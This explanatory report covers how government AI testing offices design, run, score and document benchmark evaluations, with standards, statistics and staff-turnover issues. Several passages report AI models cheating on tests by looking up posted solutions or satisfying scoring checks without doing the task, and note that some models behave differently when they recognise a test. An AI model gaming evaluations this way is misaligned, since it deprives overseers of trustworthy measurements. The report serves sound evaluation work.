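# How public institutions keep the ability to test AI systems: benchmark standards, test maintenance and staff turnover

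## What a government AI testing office does, and what it needs to keep doing it

Since 2023, several governments have opened small offices that test advanced AI systems. They find out what a new model can do (such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided), how well its safeguards hold against misuse, and how it compares with earlier models. Ministers, security agencies, regulators and the developers use the results. The work requires people who understand both machine learning and a field such as computer security or biology, and many of them leave within two or three years. An office therefore has to organize its work so that its results can still be trusted after the people who produced them have left.

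The basic unit of the work is the evaluation, a planned procedure for finding out what an AI system can do or tends to do. It produces a result that others can use. Trying out a chatbot for an afternoon isn't an evaluation, because it has no plan and usually produces no result.

### The offices

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *About* page, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

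Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI is a research unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In September 2026 it listed six small teams, none of them hiring. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put the center's budget at about an eighth of AISI's.

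The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The European Commission (2026) expects about 40 openings for contract staff in enforcement during 2027.

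In 2024, Singapore gave the job to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which took the title Singapore AI Safety Institute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links these offices with those of other countries so they can agree on methods. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and had changed its name by the end of 2025, as UK AISI noted in its review of that year. The Network met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

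The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can compel developers to act. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and corrective measures from their makers, and impose sanctions. The other bodies have an advisory role. AISI and CAISI test closed models because the developers let them, and CAISI does so under agreements it describes as voluntary. Both can also test any model that is free to download.

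### From a question to a choice of tests

The steps of an evaluation are easiest to follow in a real case. On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the numerical weights that make it work and run it on their own machines. Testers at what was then CAISI evaluated it and reported their results and methods in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8.

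An evaluation begins when someone in government has a question about an AI system. The question may come from a buyer. For example, NIST has announced an agreement under which CAISI supports the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, in evaluating AI at the point of procurement. The evaluation of GLM-5.2 was instead part of a standing task, the assessment of foreign systems, and addressed broad questions about how capable the model is, how secure it is, and what its safeguards block.

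Testers have to turn that into something they can measure. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes one way, in which testers map a pathway from an AI capability to a harm, such as from coding skill to an attack on critical infrastructure, and build tests for the capabilities along it. Ideally, they also decide in advance which score would be alarming. An office can write all of this down, but it is harder to record why an expert believed that performance on a harmless stand-in task reflects performance on the dangerous one, because nobody can check that belief by running the dangerous task.

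Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems or to track one over time. For example, SMT 2025 has 58 advanced high-school mathematics problems, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far the model gets toward a working attack on each.

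An office's evaluation suite is the set of benchmarks, code, data and scoring tools it keeps ready to run. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI used nine capability benchmarks, from hacking to mathematics, plus private tests of safeguards and of resistance to hijacking. By May 2025, when UK AISI published *Our Research Agenda*, its suite for cyber misuse alone held more than 80 automated evaluations.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. The three mathematics benchmarks have reached this point, with GLM-5.2 and the four models compared with it all scoring between 95 and 100 percent. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language, still separated the same five models, with scores from 42 to 80.

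Benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. SWE-Bench Verified is vulnerable because it uses real bugs from public software projects, and the fixes are public too. CAISI's own benchmark, PortBench, is private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

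CAISI (2026) had found a similar gap that spring with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks its developer reported, but only about as capable as an eight-month-old one on CAISI's. Contamination would produce such a gap, but so would a developer's choice of favorable benchmarks, and the gap alone isn't enough to distinguish them. CAISI ruled out such selection in its own testing by committing to its set of benchmarks without regard to the results.

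A testing office can easily write down which benchmarks it uses and why, but it probably needs someone who has watched many models work through a benchmark to notice that it is becoming less useful before the scores make that obvious.

### Access and elicitation

CAISI did not need permission to test GLM-5.2, because it could download the weights and run them on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a configuration error had degraded the model. An office can buy servers, and the settings fit on half a page. Someone on the staff had to think of the check, but it is now on record for the next team to copy.

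Closed models are harder to test. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Anthropic and OpenAI models that the public does not get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. In 2024, AISI listed more extensive needs: a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse, access to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers. A contract can cover the first two, but the discussions depend much more on which people take part.

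Poor access to a model makes its test results less precise. When the British and American offices jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, they could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. The overall cyber score in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

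The next task is elicitation, which means prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do. The GLM-5.2 case suggests that this is more than a refinement. Z.ai publishes a short prompt that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower, a drop larger than the spread between the five models on any of the three benchmarks. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have ranked GLM-5.2 last on all three, and might have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

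Suppose that one engineer had found the prompt and told nobody. The office would then have key-person dependence, meaning that only one or a few people can run, repair or interpret a test. If she left, her successor would test the next GLM model without the prompt, and the office would wrongly report a decline.

AISI's preregistration covers part of this risk. Its staff write, review and approve the methods and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. For elicitation, however, the plan contains only protocols and guidelines. It leaves out the final prompts, tool set-ups and settings, which come from experiments run after access begins. Unless somebody records these details afterwards, they are lost when the experimenter leaves.

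### The run and the scoring

For longer tasks the testers place the model inside a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools, read what comes back and try again. CAISI used a standard one from Inspect, the open-source testing framework that AISI built. Each attempt also needs a budget, which CAISI counted in weighted tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word):

$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,T$$

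Here *O* is the number of tokens the model writes, *U* the number of unique tokens it reads, and *T* the total it reads. An attempt that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 1 million are unique, comes to 630,000. That is below CAISI's limit of 1 million for PortBench but above its limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

The limits set for a test run affect its result. In mid-2026 UK AISI showed that raising the cap on computing changes the measured capability. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI thinks the likely reason is its prompts, scaffold and budget. Still, the run is the easiest step to hand over, because an office can store the software and settings exactly.

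Scoring is simple when a program can do it. On PortBench, for example, the score is the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes. Open-ended answers need a grader, usually another AI model that applies a rubric. At AISI, subject experts write the rubrics, and staff calibrate the automatic graders against human experts' scores. When an expert leaves, the office keeps her rubric but loses her ability to see when the grader has misread an unusual answer.

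CAISI then merged the separate scores into one scale with item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model *i* has a capability $\theta_i$, each task *j* a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it succeeds about 91% of the time. The overall scale for GLM-5.2 drew on 35 models and 15 benchmarks, some of them carried over from earlier reports. A new model's place on the scale depends partly on old results, and on whether the people who produced them worked the same way.

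### Reading the logs and writing the report

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Testers often discover that a test falls short only when they read the logs, the step-by-step transcripts of what a model did. In the benchmark CVE-Bench, for example, a model has to exploit a particular software flaw and prove it by producing some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. In late 2025 CAISI reported that several models had produced the effect without exploiting the flaw, and the scoring program had still given them the point.

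Other models looked up the answers. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used solutions posted online to solve a hacking challenge. This differs from contamination, in which the answers are in the model's training data. A model can look up answers during a test even if the benchmark is newer than the model. Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks at the time. By July 2026, UK AISI was reporting cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

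Finding such cases is slow work. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from its tests, and many transcripts of this kind run to dozens of pages. CAISI warned that spot checks may miss rare behaviour, so it used a language model to search the logs, and people confirmed the cases of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a multi-step procedure that CAISI helped to write with AISI and other evaluators, and AISI has released a tool for it, Inspect Scout. No procedure can determine whether a given shortcut counts as cheating, because that depends on what the benchmark's designers meant to measure. If they left no record of this, their successors have to guess.

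The final step is the report, which staff often write to a tight deadline and in which they must decide how strongly to state the findings. In AISI's 2024 scheme, a quick automated round took one to two weeks and a deep one with outside experts took several weeks. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that had it build an attack step by step. CAISI called the overall picture mixed and suggested that the safeguards fail when a request lacks an openly malicious framing. The people who reached that conclusion knew how both tests worked, and either result alone would have been badly misleading.

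The decision to publish test results is separate from the decision to run the tests. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the American centre had stopped releasing its reports on how particular systems performed.

### Repeating the result three years later

A testing office needs to produce results that people who were not there can repeat, and compare with new results, in three years' time. A new team in July 2029 might want to know whether that year's open-weight models have closed the gap that CAISI measured. To repeat the GLM-5.2 result, the team would need the same compressed weights, Z.ai's prompt, the scaffold as it stood in 2026, the token budgets, the private PortBench tasks and the grading models, some of which their makers may have withdrawn by then. The result is repeatable if the team gets the old score again within its margin of error. Comparing is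 harder, because the team must run the 2029 model under conditions close enough to the old ones that a difference in score comes from the models and not from the testers. CAISI's published account supplies a good part of this list, but the private tasks and most of the reasons behind the choices exist only in the office's files and in the memory of its staff.

To meet that demand, an office needs written standards for choosing, running and reporting benchmarks, and a sound way to compare scores across years and teams. It also needs to keep its test suite in repair. Older government programmes that test on hidden data have decades of experience with this work. The office also has to understand why its evaluators leave and record what they know before they do. Partners abroad and outside contractors can do some of the work, but all of it depends on secure funding and legal authority.

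## Standards for choosing, running and reporting a benchmark

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the closest thing testers have to a written standard for benchmarks. CAISI released the draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They are mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, and they apply only to tests scored by software.

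NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The Network was still citing the initial draft in July 2026, and NIST has since released newer drafts on related subjects, including AI 200-2 in August. NIST announced another on November 24 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is open for comment until February 22. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system with a task.

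### The nine practices in NIST's draft

The draft has nine practices in three stages, and the first is to write down the objective. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the objective covers what people will use the result for and which ability, called the construct, the test should measure. The intended use changes the test. Someone buying office software wants to know how a model usually performs, but a security agency wants to know the most an attacker could get out of it. NIST allows for both, noting that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior" (quoted by Princeton University researchers in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

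The second practice is to select a benchmark. Testers record what each candidate measures, and whether it measures the construct directly or only something related to it. This is harder than it looks because a benchmark's name often suggests that it measures more than it does. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) makes eight recommendations on the problem, starting with defining the phenomenon and ending with justifying construct validity. Testers also have to decide whether a benchmark is the right tool. According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks a good fit for structured tasks with stable answers that software can verify, and a poorer fit for subjective tasks or ones that involve a human.

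The next step is to set the protocol, which specifies which questions to include, how to word the prompt, how to query the model and how to score its answers. NIST gives four design principles for this: comparability, external validity (whether the result holds outside the test), cost control, and performance optimization, which is NIST's term for elicitation. These principles can conflict. For example, comparability suggests giving every model the same prompt, but elicitation suggests giving each model the prompt that suits it best. Strictly requiring the same prompt for every model would have denied GLM-5.2 its developer's prompt and put it last in mathematics.

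The protocol also specifies what the model may use. For agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, the draft covers the scaffold, stopping conditions, and limits on tokens, time and money, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). Internet access matters especially because a model with a search engine can look up the answers.

Three practices then deal with writing the code, running the evaluation while tracking its results, and debugging it. The last three cover analysis and reporting. For the analysis, NIST identifies two sources of uncertainty that add together. A model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and the questions in the benchmark are only a sample of those that its makers could have written. For *n* questions with *K* attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

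$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between attempts at the same question. More attempts per question shrink only the second term. An office with a short benchmark therefore can't make up for having few questions by running it repeatedly, although repeated runs do show how erratic the model is. NIST develops the statistics further in a companion paper, AI 800-3.

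NIST asks evaluators to report uncertainty, share details and data, and make claims no broader than the test supports. CAISI notes that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars. NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as the average, and it lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) goes further and calls for compulsory release of question-by-question data in a standard format. Reporting results for each question may be the most useful of the nine practices for an office that loses its staff. If a question turns out to have a wrong answer key, a new team can drop it and recalculate the old scores, which it couldn't do with only an average.

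### What the Network added for outside testers

In July 2026 the Network published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI systems and are neither the developer nor the government. The document follows the order of NIST's draft and often refers readers to it for detail, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that the practices work. Much of the document goes back to a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego in December 2025. CAISI says the preliminary consensus there reflected many of its own efforts, including the draft.

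The Network's main addition concerns elicitation, in which testers try out prompts and settings until the model performs well. If they do this on the questions that produce the final score, they inflate that score. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the benchmark into three sets with no question in common. Testers use two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. They should not look at the last set until they finish tuning.

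That split is a problem for a small benchmark. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so 20–30% is 12 to 17 problems. For a model that solves half of them, a score from 15 problems has a 95% margin of error of about ±25 points, compared with about ±13 points for all 58. The Network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in the tuning set usually matters more than its share. An office could also tune on an older benchmark of the same kind and keep all of the new one for testing.

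The Network resolves the conflict between comparability and elicitation by setting separate rules for scoring and for the prompt and settings. Scoring should always be the same for every model. The prompt and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do, but should stay fixed if the aim is to see how they respond to the same prompt. CAISI used Z.ai's prompt for GLM-5.2, which fits the aim of finding out what a model can do.

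When another AI model does the grading, the Network asks testers to compare a representative sample of its marks with human marks. Testers may also use several graders and measure how often they agree. The same check applies to programs that search transcripts for cheating. In a specialised field such as virology, the human marking has to be done by the kind of expert an office struggles to keep. A stored set of answers with expert marks would let later staff check a new grader without that expert, at least until models begin to give answers unlike any in the set.

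The record-keeping rules are the most clearly useful to a successor. Testers should keep full logs of the model's work and the grader's. They should also record the exact version of the model, the company that served it, all the settings and the commit hash, a code that identifies one state of the software. They should label each log as coming from a debugging run, a tuning run or the final test. The benchmark gets a three-part version number such as 1.2.0, in which the first figure changes with the design, the second with additions and the third with bug fixes. The Network also wants testers to record which settings they tried and rejected, and why. AISI's preregistered plans lack this record.

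Some faults come from outside the office. A provider may serve a weakened version of a model, for example one with compressed numbers or a shorter maximum input. The Network advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference, much as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

The document does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), studies of uplift, or tests of what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. It also excludes agents, although many of its practices apply to them. Of the tests that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, the document fits the mathematics benchmarks best, because PortBench is a long task with tools and was built by CAISI itself, and the tests of safeguards count as red-teaming.

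Other publications cover parts of the gap. NIST's draft discusses agents at some length, and Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, argues for starting from existing open-source tasks and tools so that builders can spend their effort on expertise and validation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives a developer's advice on testing whether a model responds appropriately to a request. The Network plans to address agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Interpreting results is harder to cover in a document, and it is also the task for which an office depends most on experienced people.

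### How a standard is made, and how long it takes

NIST guidance is the simplest kind of standard to produce. Staff write a draft, publish it, take comments (for 60 days in the case of AI 800-2) and revise it. No outside body votes on the text, and nobody has to follow it. The guidance can still have influence early on, as when the Network built on AI 800-2 within six months, while it was still a draft.

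Formal international standards on AI come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies propose projects, provide the experts who draft the text, and comment and vote on the drafts. A draft passes the main vote if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process usually takes about three years, and published standards are reviewed at least every five years.

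NIST is trying to shorten the early part of the standards process with "zero drafts", texts that it develops with public input and offers to standards bodies as a starting point. One is a general framework for AI testing, which NIST intends to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. In NIST's outline, practitioners first define their objectives, then derive requirements from them and choose methods to match. Comments on the outline were due in September 2025. NIST has since produced the full text of another zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which covers what developers should publish about their systems.

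The European bodies CEN and CENELEC work similarly to ISO, but their AI standards can have legal weight. If the European Commission accepts one as a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the AI Act requirements it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies for a set of these standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

Industry consortia are faster, and they can produce the test itself. MLCommons, whose members include chip makers, AI developers and universities, is best known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware. It released a trial version of a chatbot safety benchmark in April 2024 and version 1.0, AILuminate, that December. Their weakness is that companies help design the tests for their own products.

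| Route | Who settles the text | Time | What following it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance | NIST staff, after public comment | Usable as a draft at once; no final AI 800-2 so far | No formal status |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, by vote | About three years | International recognition |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies, often at the Commission's request | More than the two years the Commission allowed | Presumption of conformity with EU law, if harmonised |
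| MLCommons | Member organisations | Eight months from trial version to version 1.0 | A score on a shared test |

A benchmark can stop being useful in less time than most of these processes take. SMT 2025 takes its problems from a 2025 competition and was saturated by July 2026, so its useful life was at most about eighteen months. If a three-year process chose such a benchmark at the start, it would end up recommending a test that could no longer distinguish between leading models. Formal standards are therefore better suited to methods, while a consortium or a testing office is better suited to the tests themselves.

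EU law mostly follows that division. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. This duty is light, because the Commission doesn't have to write, fund or approve any benchmark, and the paragraph sets no deadline.

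The demands on the most advanced general-purpose models are more specific. In July 2025 the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test, and reproducibility means that another team can get the same result by following the same procedure. A developer could meet much of this by following NIST's nine practices and keeping the records that the Network describes, but would still have to demonstrate external validity separately.

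Nobody seems to have shown yet how much such standards improve testing. A January 2026 NIST report describes a process for identifying and measuring what AI standards achieve, but doesn't present it as the definitive method.

### The comments sent to NIST

The Princeton researchers' main criticism is that a single accuracy score hides whether a model is reliable. Suppose two agents each solve 70 of 100 tasks. One solves the same 70 every time, and the other has a 70% chance of solving each task on each attempt. After five runs, the first has solved 70 tasks all five times and the second only about 17 ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$). Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they can't do this with the second because it can fail at any task.

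The group had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They say the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also recommend rewording prompts and deliberately introducing faults to see whether the result holds.

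The researchers call their findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks, and they are recommending their own framework. Five runs also cost about five times as much as one. The argument is strongest for a buyer who wants to leave an agent to work alone, and weaker for tests of misuse, since an attacker can often try again and one success in five may be enough. The researchers also found that mistakes in answer keys distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents lost marks for being confident in answers that were in fact right. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

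A coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society organisations wrote about harms that the draft does not address. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), listed first, had tried the guidance on a real case, in which testers looked for racial bias in the houses that language models recommended to buyers. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the coalition concludes that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. A team can carry out all nine practices well and still miss discrimination if nobody decided to look for it.

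The coalition wants evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently and whether its outputs disadvantage protected groups overall. It also asks NIST to support new benchmarks for these fields. The letter gives no figures from the housing test, and it asks for some requirements that voluntary guidance can't impose. Its practical findings are still useful to a testing office, because manual audits caught invented content and broken prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that the grading model's provider may withdraw it, which would break the whole evaluation, and asks for written replacement plans.

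The Box Commons, a small organization that works on credentials for AI agents, objects that NIST's draft treats an evaluation as a single event. It says the draft gives no guidance on how often to repeat a test or what change in a model should trigger a new one. An office with high turnover especially needs such a rule, because the people who would have known that an old result was out of date may have left.

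NIST does not seem to have answered any of these comments in public. It had no plans to publish the feedback on AI 800-2, though it told people commenting on its August draft that it might release their comments. The Network's document moves slightly toward the Princeton position. It recommends running several attempts per question, within budget, and refers readers to the Princeton group's research on the reliability of agents. It does not cover testing for discrimination.

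### Whether standards freeze immature methods

AI testing is a young field, and a standard written now may preserve its mistakes. CAISI's open questions include when to use AI systems to test other AI systems and how to validate AI graders, but the Network is already advising evaluators on both. If an agency or a court came to treat that advice as the standard for a proper test, testers would have less reason to look for better methods.

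This objection seems right about the content of tests. CVE-Bench, one of the agent benchmarks in NIST's draft, turned out to have a faulty scoring program, and SMT 2025 stopped being useful within about eighteen months. A standard that required either test would have kept offices running it after they knew about the problem.

Rules about procedure go out of date more slowly. Keeping tuning questions separate from test questions, recording the settings and stating the margin of error would all make sense for a benchmark that nobody has built yet. These are ordinary habits of experimental science, and omitting them already causes problems, as the case of Z.ai's prompt shows.

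Procedure and content can't be fully separated, however. The Network warns that automating the grading pushes testers toward abilities that a machine can easily score. Careful procedure can also give false comfort, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and researchers don't yet know how to measure this when a model gives no sign of it in its text. Cost is also a problem, since the Network doesn't say which practices a small organisation should put first. AISI reports that INESIA, France's evaluation institute, suggests starting from the decision that the result will inform and running light tests before deep ones.

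Standardising procedure and reporting, but not the tests themselves, still looks better than the alternatives, provided that figures such as the 70–80% split stay advisory and that someone revises the text regularly. NIST has said that it will update its guidelines as the science advances, but AI 800-2 is apparently still in its first draft, so NIST has not yet shown how quickly it can do so.

### One benchmark, reported twice

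Suppose an office compares two models on an invented benchmark of 400 written firewall configurations, each with one fault. The model has to name the fault, and another AI model grades the answer. The office could report the result like this:

> Model B scored 74% on the firewall benchmark, ahead of Model A on 70%. B is the stronger model for cyber defence.

A reader can't tell which versions of the models the office tested, how many attempts they had, or whether four points is more than luck. Cyber defence also covers far more than spotting faults on paper. A report that follows the NIST and Network practices would be longer:

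> The office tested whether Model B finds faults in written firewall configurations more often than Model A, to help a purchasing agency choose between them. The test does not cover repairing faults or working on a live network. The office used version 1.2.0 of the benchmark. Staff tried out prompts on 5 configurations, tuned the prompts on 295 and kept 100 configurations for the final run. Each model made five attempts at each configuration in the final run, without internet access. Model A scored 70% and Model B 74%, a difference of 4 points with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10. Two engineers marked 50 answers from each model by hand and found that the grader had wrongly failed three answers from Model A and one from Model B. These results do not show that either model is better at this task. The attached file gives the model versions, providers, prompts, settings, logs and separate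 results for each configuration.

To get the interval, the testers subtract A's success rate from B's on each of the 100 configurations. If those differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of their average is $30/\sqrt{100} = 3$ points, and the interval is $4 \pm 1.96 \times 3$, or about −1.9 to 9.9 points. This includes zero, so B's lead could be due to chance.

The hand marking weakens the lead further. It found that the grader had wrongly failed three of the trailing model's 50 answers (6%) and one of the leading model's 50 (2%). If those rates held for the whole test, both models would have scored 76%. Fifty answers per model are too few to be sure of that, so the testers should fix the grader's rubric, regrade all the answers from the stored logs and publish the new scores. Until then, the purchasing agency would probably do better to choose on price.

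## Comparing scores across years, versions and testing teams

The 4-point gap on the firewall benchmark could have been due to chance, even though one team tested both models on the same questions. Over several years, changes to the questions, prompts or software can also be mistaken for progress or decline in the models.

### What a score estimates

A score is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on what the office wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

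Most readers of a test report want generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is suited to the narrower task of checking that a rebuilt test still works as before. Its standard error is smaller because it includes only the variance between attempts at the same question. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 500 questions, and its chances of success range evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The 95% margin of error is about ±1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and ±2.8 points for generalized accuracy. If a new team reran this test on the same model and scored two points lower, it should look for a change in the set-up, because luck alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 1.6 points between two runs.

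These margins assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 when he allowed for it. An office therefore needs a record of which questions are grouped together.

### NIST's statistical model

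Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI testers use. For right-or-wrong answers, a model of this type has the form

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - \delta_j + e_{ij}, \qquad \delta_j \sim N(0,\sigma_\delta^2), \quad e_{ij} \sim N(0,\sigma_e^2)$$

As in CAISI's scale for GLM-5.2, $p_{ij}$ is the chance of success, $\theta_i$ is the AI model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the question's difficulty. The added residual $e_{ij}$ covers whatever makes this AI model unusually good or bad at this question. Luck also affects the results, because a model with a 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten on average. Testers need to run each question several times to tell the residual from luck.

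The mixed model also treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population, so testers can estimate how an AI system would do on questions that nobody has written yet.

The NIST team tried the method on 22 leading models and three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the different methods gave similar scores on GPQA-Diamond but margins of different widths. For generalized accuracy, the usual simple average had the widest margins and the mixed model the narrowest. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an office could correctly report that one model scored higher than another on the test without good evidence that it is better at science.

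The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to check. Results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between attempts at the same question on the argument task. To get a more precise score, an office would do better to write more table questions but run the existing argument questions more times.

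Question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the GPQA-Diamond questions were for the models. The office therefore can't rely on an expert to write a replacement question of equal difficulty, and has to measure the new question's difficulty by running models on it.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, some of which testers can check, according to NIST. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of AI models made difficulty estimates and rankings unstable. A new office with results from five models, three of them from one developer, should probably stay with simple averages.

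### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answered different questions, or if only their average scores survive, testers combine the two standard errors. If both answered the same questions and the separate results survive, testers can make a paired comparison, as in the firewall example, using the standard deviation $s_d$ of the differences between the two models on each question:

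$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose Model A gets 410 of 500 questions right (82%) and Model B gets 395 (79%). The standard errors are 1.72 and 1.82 points, which combine to 2.50. The unpaired 95% interval for the gap is 3 ± 4.9 points, or from −1.9 to 7.9.

Now suppose the office has the result for each question. A alone was right on 45 questions and B alone on 30. On the other 425, both were right or both were wrong, so the difference is zero. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.386, which gives a standard error of 1.73 points and an interval of ±3.4, or from −0.4 to 6.4.

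Neither interval excludes zero, so the office still can't say that A is better, but the paired interval comes much closer. If the same rates held on a longer test, the paired interval would exclude zero at about 640 questions and the unpaired one at about 1,340. Pairing therefore has about the same effect as doubling the number of questions, and it takes no extra testing if someone kept the file.

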